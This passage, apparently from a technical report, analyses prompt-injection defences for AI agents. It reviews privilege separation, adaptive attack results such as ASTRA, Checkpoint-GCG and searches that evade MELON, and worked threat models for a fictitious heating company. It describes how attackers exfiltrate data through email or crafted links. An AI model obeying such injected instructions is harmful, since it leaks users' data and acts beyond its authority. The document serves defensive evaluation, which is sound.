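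Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should provide another reliable check.

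The Rule of Two would cover the agent that deletes files if the developer counts those files as a sensitive system. Its per-session limit is less useful if the agent has a memory. For example, the note saved from the supplier's invoice could load in a later session that has access to private data but no obviously untrusted input. The company would therefore have to treat the note itself as untrusted.

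Both rules can exclude useful work. To answer a supplier's query for the accounts clerk, the assistant has to read an outsider's email, look up the company's records and send a reply. If it loses any of these abilities, the clerk has to do part of the job. The assistant could draft the reply for the clerk to approve, but Brodt and colleagues warn that human error limits this protection. After approving many harmless drafts, the clerk may not read the next one carefully.

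David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. If the software applied it perfectly, an injection could make the system do only what the attacker could already do, and G would be empty. If a document had several authors, the model would keep only the rights they all share.

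This may be the clearest rule for anonymous strangers, but it is hard to apply to ordinary office work. The software has to identify who wrote each piece of text, including text a colleague has pasted from elsewhere. The supplier also has no right to read the company's accounts, so an assistant that had read the supplier's query couldn't look up the answer.

#### Type-directed privilege separation

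Jacob and colleagues try to preserve more of the assistant's usefulness by splitting the work between two agents. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text, and a privileged agent that never sees this text chooses every action. Willison proposed a similar split in 2023, in which the privileged agent could pass the quarantined agent's results to the user without seeing them. That works for summarising an email, but not when the privileged agent has to make decisions based on the email's contents.

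In Jacob and colleagues' design, the quarantined agent can send the privileged one whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. A calendar agent, for example, can receive "Friday 15:00" from a list of possible times, but not an instruction to reveal the user's appointments. The design also limits the length of lists, because an attacker might otherwise encode a message as a series of numbers.

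They compared protected and unprotected agents on three tasks. Usefulness is the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly without an attack.

| Task | Usefulness without the defence | Usefulness with it | Attack success without the defence | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

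The tests used one fixed injection for each task, which would normally be weak evidence that a defence can stop a determined attacker. But the argument for this defence is based on its design, because even an attacker who knows the whole design can't send a sentence through a field that accepts only a number. The tests mainly check that the software follows that design.

The effect on usefulness varied greatly. In the bug-fixing test, the protected agent solved about 81 of 180 problems (45%), compared with 123 for the unprotected one. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to missing context, since the protected agent received the type of bug and the suspicious lines of code but not the reporter's explanation. They still consider 45% substantial, but a company would have to decide whether the added security is worth losing about a third of its successful fixes.

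In the shopping test, the quarantined agent turned each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The original test had no reviews, and an agent succeeded by finding a product with the right features and price. Jacob and colleagues generated the reviews afterwards, so an agent could do well without learning anything from them. The test therefore doesn't show that the two scores preserve what a shopper needs to know.

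The security guarantee also depends on which text the developer treats as untrusted. In the shopping design, the quarantined agent reads the reviews and the privileged agent reads the rest of the product page. This split stops a malicious reviewer from injecting instructions, but a malicious seller might still put them in the product description. The bug-fixing design similarly protects against the author of a bug report but trusts the repository's existing files.

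The calendar design may let an outsider's words reach the privileged agent later. The quarantined agent writes a description of the meeting, which the software adds to the calendar without showing it to the privileged agent. But the privileged agent can read the calendar, so it could see the description if the software includes descriptions when it next loads the calendar. A developer could prevent this by continuing to treat saved descriptions as untrusted.

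Type-directed separation doesn't stop false information either. A dishonest reviewer can still try to get a product a score of 10, and a misleading bug report can direct the agent to the wrong file. The shopping agent limits such deception by using the median score, so one extreme review has little effect. A developer also has to run at least two agents for each task and decide in advance which facts the privileged agent will need.

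## Testing with more access than real attackers have

Developers can argue from the design of type-directed separation that it will work. They have no such argument for a model trained to ignore injected instructions, or for a filter that looks for them, so they have to test these defences by attacking them. A low success rate may mean only that their attacks were weak.

Evaluators try to compensate by giving themselves advantages that real attackers rarely have, such as the model's weights, the defence's source code or a score after every attempt. They usually call these advantages "access", though most of them are knowledge or feedback.

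### Kerckhoffs's principle

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) both appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle to justify testing defences against well-informed attackers. The principle is that a system should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed it for military ciphers in 1883, and the mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". An army can change a key quickly, but it can't quickly replace a machine that thousands of operators have learned to use.

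The heating company could treat its ordering software's password as a key, because it can replace the password in minutes. A hidden phrase inside a defence is harder to classify. If every installation uses the same phrase, anyone with a copy of the software can read it, so the phrase is part of the design. If the software generates a new random phrase for each request, the phrase works more like a key.

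A test that gives the attacker more access than real attackers have can still limit which inputs they control. *RedVisor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which the model inspects its input before answering. In its threat model, the attacker has all the model's parameters, including those of the defence, and fully controls the retrieved material, but can't change the system prompt or the user's request.

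Nasr and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs when they assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, though this is separate from assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. They want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break, and they don't count it as secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it in a day. That is a sensible standard for a claim of robustness, but a company choosing between two imperfect defences would still want to know which is harder to break.

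### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences, ten with prompt injections and two with jailbreaks. They define three levels of access to the model. A white-box attacker can use the model's parameters to compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output. An attacker at the next level can send any input and see the probability of each possible token, and one at the lowest level sees only the finished text.

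These levels mainly describe what the attacker can observe about the model. The benchmark determines which part of the input the attacker can write. In the tests on AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, the attacker's text appeared in the results that the agent's tools returned.

Nasr and colleagues used only adaptive attacks, meaning that they optimised each one against the particular defence it targeted. They describe each attack as a loop that proposes texts, scores them, selects the best and updates how it proposes more. They ran this loop in four ways.

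| Family of attack | Where new text comes from | Effort in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Token replacements that the gradients suggest | One defence only, as Nasr and colleagues consider the method unreliable for text |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model that learns from rewards for successful attacks | 32 sessions of five rounds for each test case |
| Search | A language model that revises promising earlier attempts | Up to 800 queries for each test case |
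| Human | Contestants who revise their own attempts | More than 500 people and 40 challenges |

The next table gives the results of the automated attacks. Each percentage is the share of test cases in which the attack eventually found a text that worked. The filter figures come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Type of defence | How it should work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Markers or reminders in the input keep the model on its task | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
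| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ: 100%; Meta-SecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | A separate classifier flags malicious text | PromptGuard: 94%; Protect AI and Model Armor: 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Secret knowledge | An injection disturbs a hidden check | MELON: 95%; Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case |

Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in as few as 1% of cases against these defences, but adaptive search raised the rate above 95%. The 1% figure overstates how well Spotlighting works even against fixed attacks, because it comes from a model already trained with Meta-SecAlign. Without Spotlighting, the same attack succeeded against that model in only 5% of cases. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded in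 28% of cases with Spotlighting and 30% without.

GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than the other models. The search succeeded against it in 75% of cases with no added defence and 47% with Spotlighting. This drop of 28 points over 80 cases is nearly four times its standard error, although Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defences make a model no more robust. They expect that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible but untested.

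The results for MELON show most clearly how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If both runs make any of the same tool calls, MELON treats the results as containing an injection. With feedback but no information about MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of cases against Llama 3.3 70B. Given full details, it found texts that asked the model to behave differently during a summary, and the rate rose to 95%. The channel and the model stayed the same, so knowledge of the defence probably accounts for most of the 19-point gain.

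An outsider wouldn't have access to some of this feedback. In the tests of filters, the attack received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a customer in the heating company's chat window wouldn't normally see. Data Sentinel checks whether a second model can still repeat a secret phrase after reading the input. The attack's score against Data Sentinel included how likely that model was to repeat the phrase.

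As a group, human attackers did better than the search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Contestants didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Nasr and colleagues describe the contestants' information and feedback as limited, but they had far more of both than someone emailing a company's assistant would get.

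The group's 100% success rate is also a poor guide to how likely any one attempt was to succeed. Nasr and colleagues report that contestants beat every challenge, but in the challenges that combined GPT-5 with the Protect AI filter, the share of successful submissions rounded to 0.0%, which means that fewer than 1 in 2,000 worked.

None of the 12 defences was one in which the agent settles on its plan before it reads outside text. Nasr and colleagues left these out because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and they note that such defences suit fewer tasks and make agents less useful. Their results are strong evidence against relying on a model or a filter to recognise an injection, but not against limiting what injected text can make the system do.

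### Attacks that use weights and checkpoints

StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in the part of its input that special markers label as data. Their developers tested them with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard white-box attack that adds tokens to an injection and improves them one at a time. SecAlign resisted it almost completely, which could mean that SecAlign was strong or that GCG was weak.

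Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, found that GCG's gradients guided it little better than random choice. The attack they published that July, ASTRA, makes use of attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights. If Aⱼ is the weight that one head gives to token j, and J is the set of tokens in the injected instruction, the attack tries to reduce

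1 − Σ Aⱼ, summed over the tokens j in J.

This value is zero when the head gives all its attention to the injected instruction. ASTRA combines the values for different heads, giving more weight to the heads that more strongly affect the attacker's chosen reply. It then uses GCG to refine the result.

The table shows how often each attack made a model protected by SecAlign print a chosen word. Each rate is based on 40 test cases.

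| Tokens the attacker could add | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, ASTRA | Mistral 7B, GCG | Mistral 7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

StruQ was weaker. Between them, the two attacks succeeded in 38 of 40 cases on Mistral and 31 of 40 on Llama.

Pandya and colleagues recommend testing defences at several token budgets, since a real attacker can often add far more than 20 tokens. But their first increase, from 20 tokens to 25, also changed where the attacker could write. The first 20 tokens all came after the injected instruction, and the extra five came before it. ASTRA's jump from 20% to 57.5% on Llama may be due as much to the new position as to the extra length.

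Pandya and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights, knows the surrounding software and can see the full context, including the user's request. They say that access to the full context is often unrealistic, and they treat getting the injected text to the model as a separate problem. They didn't test whether the finished injections would work for someone who knew less, so their results don't show how often an outsider would succeed.

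Yang and colleagues give the evaluator access to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers often save while fine-tuning it. This access is even rarer outside the developer's own company. The early checkpoints are still easy to attack. The method, Checkpoint-GCG, finds tokens that work on an early checkpoint, uses them as the starting point for attacking the next one, and continues until it reaches the finished model. In tests with 50 cases for each model, it succeeded in up to 100% of cases against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. Ordinary GCG succeeded in 6% of cases against SecAlign on Llama 3 8B, and running it for longer hardly helped.

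They also tested attackers with less, which makes their results more useful for judging outsiders.

| What the attacker has | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The target's checkpoints and the full prompt | Models with SecAlign | Up to 96% |
| The target's checkpoints, but not the prompt | Llama 3 8B with SecAlign | 75.3% |
| The weights before and after fine-tuning, but no checkpoints | Llama 3 8B with SecAlign | 90% |
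| Checkpoints of a related model; can only send prompts to the target | Meta-SecAlign 8B, based on Llama 3.1 | 63.9% |
| Checkpoints of a model from another family; can only send prompts to the target | Meta-SecAlign 8B | 0% |

For the second row, Yang and colleagues used ten prompts to prepare one string of tokens, then tried it on 198 others. For the third, they blended the two sets of weights in different proportions to imitate the missing checkpoints. That test had only 20 cases, so the true rate could be between about 70% and 97%.

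The 63.9% is the most worrying result for a company using a publicly available defended model, because the attacker needed no practice on the target. But the attacker only had to make the model print a word, and the new prompts came from the same collection as the ten used for preparation. The strings prepared for SecAlign worked less well on prompts from another collection. Stealing data through an agent's tools could be harder still.

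Yang and colleagues argue that privileged testing gave an early warning, because "realistic" attacks, such as those by Nasr and colleagues, later broke the same defences. However, Nasr and colleagues' attack on StruQ used the probability of the target phrase as its score, which many commercial interfaces don't return. The attack was more realistic than one with checkpoints, but it still relied on information that most outsiders couldn't get.

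### How developers test their own defences

Outsiders can't run white-box tests on a closed model, so Pandya and colleagues left out OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, although they say it works on the same principles as StruQ and SecAlign. Yang and colleagues report that OpenAI has deployed it in GPT-4o mini and the GPT-5 series. They think developers should attack their own checkpoints before release. Training already produces these checkpoints, and the attack costs about as much to run as a standard evaluation. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommend that companies also give human testers details of every defence in the system.

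The people who design a defence often design the adaptive attacks against it too. Liu and colleagues wrote six adaptive attacks against their defence SecInfer, some of them designed to mislead both the main model and the model that judges its answers. Designers know best where a defence might fail, but they also have a reason to stop looking once the results are good. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, including adaptive ones, but Nasr and colleagues later bypassed it.

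Results can also differ greatly between two attacks that both count as adaptive. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of Qwen3.6-27B. Their own defence, also called SecOPD, trains the model by comparing each token of its reply with what the original model would have written without the injection. GRPO, another training method, gives one reward for each whole reply.

| Version of the model | Six fixed attacks combined | Basic adaptive attack | PISmith |
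|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The basic adaptive attack imitates the markers that separate the parts of the model's input. PISmith trains a new attacking model against each defence, using feedback from the target but not its weights, and counts a case as a success if any of ten attempts works. If Meta-SecAlign's developers had tried only the basic attack, they could have truthfully reported that adaptive attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time, which would have been badly misleading.

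The 9.0% attack success rate under PISmith is a large improvement, although Peng and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may break SecOPD. They counted an attack as successful only if two judging models each rated it successful three times, which may leave out some real successes. They tested the model as an agent with tools only against a fixed attack, which succeeded in 4.7% of cases. The PISmith result comes from tests of written replies, so it isn't evidence that an agent would resist an equally determined attacker.

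Readers of a developer's headline figure should check how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker adapted to the system and which safeguards were on. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, a fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. Adaptive search with up to 800 queries succeeded in 75% of cases, and half of those successes took about 58 queries or fewer. With the PIGuard filter on, the rate was 49%. A developer could therefore accurately report a prompt injection success rate of 0%, 49% or 75% for this model, depending on the test conditions.

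### What the results imply about weaker attackers

Suppose one attacker can do everything that another can, and more. The stronger attacker's best possible attack must then succeed at least as often as the weaker one's. If s is the success rate of the best possible attack,

s(weaker) ≤ s(stronger).

Evaluators can't measure s directly, so they measure t, the success rate of the best attack they have found against the defence. Apart from sampling error, t can't be higher than s(stronger), but it may be much lower.

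A high success rate for the stronger attacker shows that this attacker is dangerous, but the weaker attacker's success rate could be anywhere from zero up to that rate. ASTRA's 82.5% success rate on Mistral therefore doesn't imply that an attacker without the model's weights would succeed even once. Testers can find out only by removing the stronger attacker's advantages and testing again, as Yang and colleagues did.

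If t is low, the defence may be good or the search may have been poor. Only a thorough search gives reason to think that t is close to s(stronger) and that weaker attackers would therefore also fail. Even then, the result is not proof. Nasr and colleagues say that an evaluation can at most fail to show that a defence is broken.

The inequality also requires the stronger attacker to have every channel that the weaker one has. Suppose an evaluator knows the model's weights but can write only in retrieved web pages, while a website visitor can forge system messages. This doesn't meet the condition, because the visitor knows far less but can write where text has more influence on the model. The heating company therefore couldn't use a white-box test on web pages to show that its chat window was safe. Similarly, a test that allows only 20 extra tokens gives little evidence about an attacker who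 owns a whole page and has room for a long invented conversation.

Most of these tests put the attacker's text straight into the model's input, so they don't measure how likely an attacker is to get it there. A model that fails 96% of the time in testing may rarely fail in use if outsiders can seldom get text into its input, but the company should then attribute the low failure rate to its access controls and not to the model.

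### The case for testing realistic attackers

Tests that give the attacker privileged access can make very different defences look equally useless. If adaptive search defeats two filters in 90% and 94% of cases, the heating company can't tell which would stop more of the crude injections its staff are likely to receive. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attacks, and say their results don't allow a full comparison between defences. A company could learn more from a test that imitates a stranger who sends one email, doesn't know the system prompt and never sees a reply. It could then compare defences by cost, how often they block legitimate messages and how many of these attacks they stop.

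Supporters of privileged testing reply that an outside attacker may learn more about the system. System prompts leak, and someone with better access can prepare an injection and pass it to others. The evidence that attacks prepared on one model work on another is good but uneven. Emails written for the simulated assistant in the LLMail-Inject contest later worked on models that the contestants had never attacked. Injections that Yang and colleagues prepared with Checkpoint-GCG worked in most cases on a model related to the one used to prepare them, but those prepared on Mistral or Qwen never worked on that same target.

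The weight a privileged result deserves also depends on the system. If the heating company uses an open-weight model, a stranger can get the weights but probably not the system prompt, so the closest test is to prepare a single injection for many unseen prompts. With a closed model, a strong search that uses only the assistant's replies would be more relevant, provided it uses the same channel as a real attacker and makes no more attempts than the company would allow.

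For actions that could do serious harm, such as changing the bank account used to pay a supplier, the company should give more weight to the white-box result, because an attacker may know more than the company realises.

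## A worked threat model for one system

The heating company needs written records of its attackers to tell which test results apply to which attackers. Each record covers one attacker using one channel, because write control, feedback and the number of attempts can differ between an attacker's channels.

The four records below describe the fictitious company on 1 October 2026. The assistant runs on a closed model, and customers can't upload files yet. The company has published its ordering software, so anyone with an account on the hosting site can comment on a bug report. When office staff use the assistant, it can read and send their email, search the web and save notes. When a developer uses it, it can access the repository and the web but no mailbox. Because of a fault, the ordering software changes any order whose number the assistant supplies, without checking who placed it.

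| Field | Customer in the chat window | Web publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Delay another customer's delivery to free an earlier slot | Obtain suppliers' prices from any heating company |
| Knowledge items | Known: the public website and the assistant's replies. Guessed: other customers' order numbers. Assume the system prompt is known after sustained use | Known: what heating companies search for. Guessed: that the reader is an agent with email. Not known: the model, system prompt, tool names and user's request |
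| Channel | Chat messages | A page on the publisher's own site |
| Write control | The whole of each message | The whole page, including hidden text |
| What triggers reading | The customer presses "send" | A staff member's question leads the assistant to search for and open the page |
| Feedback | Every reply, within seconds | Visits in the server log, and any email that a successful attack produces |
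| Attempts | 50 messages a day | One for each session that opens the page, perhaps three a month at this company |
| Attacker privilege | Can view and change their own orders | None |
| System authority reachable | Change any delivery date, open support tickets | Read and send a staff member's email, change notes, open links |
| Privilege gain | Changing other customers' delivery dates | Everything in the row above |
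| Evidence and date | The developers' review of the ordering software, 1 October 2026 | Published sandbox tests on other agents; no test of this assistant, 1 October 2026 |

| Field | Outsider who comments on the repository | Employee with administrator rights |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Put a hidden fault into the ordering software | Read the directors' email |
| Knowledge items | Known: the source code and bug reports. Guessed: that an agent reads the comments. Not known: the model and system prompt | Known: the model, system prompt, tools, filters and which staff have switched email on |
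| Channel | Comments on public bug reports | The system prompt |
| Write control | Their own comments, which they can edit later | The whole prompt |
| What triggers reading | A developer asks the assistant about the bug | Every session starts with the prompt |
| Feedback | Public replies, and any change that the assistant commits | Test sessions and the assistant's logs |
| Attempts | As many comments as the moderators tolerate | Unlimited, but each edit appears in a change log |
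| Attacker privilege | Can comment and propose changes, but not accept them | Can edit the prompt and settings, but not read other people's email |
| System authority reachable | Edit files and commit the changes | Read and send the email of everyone who has switched the feature on |
| Privilege gain | Changing the code without a maintainer's approval | Reading those mailboxes and writing in their owners' names |
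| Evidence and date | Published attacks on coding agents, and the assistant's repository permissions, 1 October 2026 | The assistant's mail permissions, 1 October 2026 |

The customer's privilege gain comes entirely from the fault in the ordering software, and would disappear if the developers fixed it.

The publisher's record has the weakest evidence. Hou and colleagues tested an attacker who similarly lacked feedback and had only one attempt at each target. On their OpenClaw-IPI benchmark, the system prompt warned the agent that tool results might contain malicious instructions. Injections prepared in advance still succeeded 28.6 percentage points more often than unprepared ones sent through the same channel. This is a reason to take the threat from a single page seriously, but the company shouldn't copy the success rate into its record, because that attacker knew the user's request and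 this publisher doesn't.

The administrator's record covers a malicious edit to the system prompt, which isn't strictly prompt injection but still gives the administrator more privileges. If the same person hid an instruction in an email to a director, that would be an injection and would need a second record, with a different channel and far less feedback for the attacker.

### Changing one field at a time

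If a contractor posts a screenshot that shows the names of the assistant's tools and the publisher sees it, only the knowledge entry changes. The publisher can now name the email tool instead of describing what the assistant should do. Plain descriptions already worked well in the AgentDojo tests, so the improvement is probably modest. Renaming the tools would help only until the next leak. The company would do better to repeat its tests with an attacker who knows the names, and to add a check outside the model that the publisher couldn't get past by knowing them. For example, once the assistant has opened a web page, the software could require the staff member's approval before it sends email to a new address.

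Now suppose the company lets customers upload files. This gives the customer a second channel and changes several other entries in the threat model. The customer can write a whole document, including text that isn't visible on the page. The assistant adds the document to the customer's record, so it may read it again weeks later when a clerk asks about that customer. The assistant can send email in the clerk's session, so the customer can reach a staff mailbox even though nobody has changed the assistant's permissions.

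Capping the number of chat messages would do little about this, since one upload may be enough. The company needs to keep the text of uploaded files out of sessions with email access. The software could extract the invoice number, date and amount into fixed fields, and the clerk could open the original if they need more. This would slow the clerk down whenever the useful part of a document is a paragraph of explanation.

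In the third case, the assistant can no longer send email, so clerks would have to send their own replies. The model is as likely as before to follow instructions on the publisher's page, but following them now achieves less. The publisher could still tell the assistant to open a link with the prices written into the address, which would deliver them to the publisher's server. The company should therefore restrict outgoing web requests too, for instance by letting the assistant open addresses from search results but not ones the model has composed.

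The administrator can turn the permission back on if it is a setting in the assistant's software, so the person who runs the mail system has to revoke it there. Even then, the administrator could add a line to the prompt telling the assistant to copy the directors' messages into its saved notes, which the administrator may be able to read. The company would also have to limit access to the notes and require a second person to approve changes to the prompt. The records for the customer and the repository commenter stay the same because neither attack uses email.

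### Success over many attempts

Suppose an injection has a 1% chance of success each time the assistant reads it. This rate and the others in the examples below are invented. One email then has a 1% chance of success, and 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. A page that agents read in 1,000 sessions produces about ten successes on average.

Those 1,000 sessions may belong to hundreds of companies. If the heating company's assistant opens the page three times, the chance that the injection succeeds at least once is about 3%. The publisher can be fairly confident of finding a victim even though each company's risk is small. The heating company's record should contain the 3% figure, although an organisation that protects many companies would care more about the ten successes expected across all the sessions.

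Unlike the average of ten, the 63% depends on independence. If one page in a hundred is worded so well that it works in every session, and the other 99 never work, a page still produces ten successes per 1,000 sessions on average. But 99 of the 100 publishers get nothing, and the other gets 1,000 victims.

Repeated attempts against one company's assistant are seldom independent, because they face the same system prompt, the same filters and whichever model the company chose. The model alone can substantially change the success rate. Mao and colleagues put injections into tool results and allowed one attempt at each of 56 test cases. Against the coding agent Codex, 8.9% succeeded when it ran on Kimi-K2.6 and 41.1% when it ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

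Suppose 2% of attempts succeed against half of all assistants and none succeed against the other half. The average success rate is again 1%, but 100 attempts against one randomly chosen assistant have only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company blocks an account after ten suspicious messages, the customer's chance of succeeding at least once falls to about 10%, unless they open another account.

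Feedback works in the attacker's favour. If qᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ).

Suppose the customer's first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each reply teaches them enough to raise the chance by a tenth of a percentage point on the next attempt. After 30 attempts, their chance of at least one success is 53%, compared with 26% for someone who learns nothing. After 100, it is 99.8%. Real attackers won't improve this steadily, and some will get stuck, but the example shows why the customer's 50 messages a day deserve more attention than 50 emails from a stranger.

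A success rate measured with feedback is a poor estimate for an attacker who has none. When Mao and colleagues removed the component that reviewed their automated researcher's findings every ten rounds, its success rate during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but its success rate on new cases, with one attempt each, fell by 17.8 points. The company should therefore use rates only from tests whose feedback and number of attempts match the record.

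### Attack potential in Common Criteria

Evaluators who certify security products already score how difficult an attack is. Their handbook, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), calls this score the attack potential. The evaluator assigns points for five factors and adds them up. A high total means the attack requires a lot from the attacker, so a low total counts against the product.

The handbook scores knowledge of the target and window of opportunity separately. It rates knowledge as public, restricted (shared with other organisations under a confidentiality agreement), sensitive (confined to particular teams) or critical (known to a few individuals). The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the target and how many copies they need. The handbook rates the window as easy if the attacker needs access for less than a day, moderate if they need less than a month,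 and difficult if they need longer.

The points below are from the 2022 edition, which has the same content as that year's ISO/IEC 18045, according to CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025). ISO published a newer edition of its standard in May 2026 (ISO, 2026), so a company seeking certification should check which edition applies. The last two columns give the scores for two of the heating company's attackers: the customer, who spends six days sending messages, and the administrator, who adds one line to the system prompt.

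| Factor | Points available | Customer | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight and 4 for up to a month; the second to sixth months raise the score to 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17, and anything longer scores 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | 0 | 7 |
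| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (attack not possible) | 4 | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 8 | 8 |

A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. Both attacks are therefore Basic, and a certified product with either weakness would fail at every level of the vulnerability assessment.

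The equal totals don't show the company which defences would work against each attacker. The customer's points come mostly from the time they must spend in the chat, which the company can influence. If the attack takes 300 messages, it lasts six days at 50 messages a day. A limit of five a day would stretch it to 60 days, raising the elapsed time to 7 points, the window to 10 and the total to 20, or High. The limit would also annoy genuine customers, someone with ten accounts could get round it, and it would make no difference to the administrator.

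Most of the administrator's points come from knowledge. Seven points reflect how hard it would be for most people to learn how the assistant handles email, but the administrator learned it at work, so the total overstates the difficulty for this attacker. Many evaluations would leave the administrator out. According to the definition that CCMB reproduces, product evaluations typically assume that administrators always follow the rules, though some assume less trust.

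The total also leaves out the consequences. Both attacks score 8, although one delays a boiler and the other exposes the directors' email. Elsewhere in their work, evaluators consider the value of what the product protects, so the omission would be a flaw only if the company ranked its risks by attack potential alone.

The publisher would be hard to score. They never need access to the company's assistant, so they would probably get no points for window of opportunity, even if the assistant had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the page. Common Criteria states that its basic model leaves out an attack's reliance on unlikely chance events, and it allows evaluators to cite that reliance to justify a different rating.

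Scores also depend on judgement, because attackers can substitute one factor for another. An expert who could finish the customer's attack in a day would score 6 for expertise, 1 for the window and 0 for the other factors. The handbook tells evaluators to use the lower-scoring combination, so the customer's score would fall to 7. It also warns that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology.

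Specialists have made such adjustments for other products. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, treats access to samples of a device separately from the window of opportunity. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026) reports a working draft of a point table for image recognition based on deep learning, and a separate project on evaluating AI functions. A table for language-model assistants would probably need to split the window of opportunity into at least the number of attempts, the feedback the attacker receives, and the event that makes the system read the text.

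### What MITRE ATLAS and OWASP have analysts record

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, along with mitigations. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage of an attack, and a technique is how they do it. The ATLAS data files also include case studies, and in September 2025 the catalogue had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies.

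An analyst using ATLAS breaks an attack into steps and finds the technique for each. Zenity, a security firm that helped MITRE add 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents, describes one called AI Agent Context Poisoning, with a sub-technique for memory. The memory sub-technique would fit a malicious note that the assistant saves and later reloads. Zenity also describes 2026 additions, including a technique for collecting passwords and keys through an agent's tools. With these labels, the company can look up known mitigations and compare its records with other organisations' incidents.

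ATLAS is particularly useful for the evidence field. Since September 2025, it has graded each technique by the evidence for its use, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The publisher's record could include this grade beside the company's own test results, which would still matter because a technique with any of the three grades may work or fail against this assistant.

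OWASP's 2025 guide *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* starts from the agent's design. The analyst considers whether the agent plans its own steps, relies on memory, uses tools, depends on authentication, involves people in its decisions or works with other agents. Each feature leads to a group of threats, such as memory poisoning or tool misuse. The heating company's assistant has a memory, tools and a clerk's login, but it works alone, so the company could skip the threats that arise between agents.

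OWASP's approach is good for finding missing records. It would lead a team that had thought only about the chat window to consider the saved notes. ATLAS is better for describing an attack once someone has thought of it. But an analyst could list every relevant technique and design feature without recording that the customer gets 50 attempts a day with full feedback, while the publisher gets three a month with almost none. The company needs that information to decide between a message limit and a restriction on web pages.

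### Keeping the records short

The obvious objection is that nobody will maintain these records. Four attacker records with 11 fields each contain 44 entries. Ten attackers with six channels each would need 660 entries, and developers who are late with a release won't update them. An outdated record can also do harm if someone relies on it to approve a new tool.

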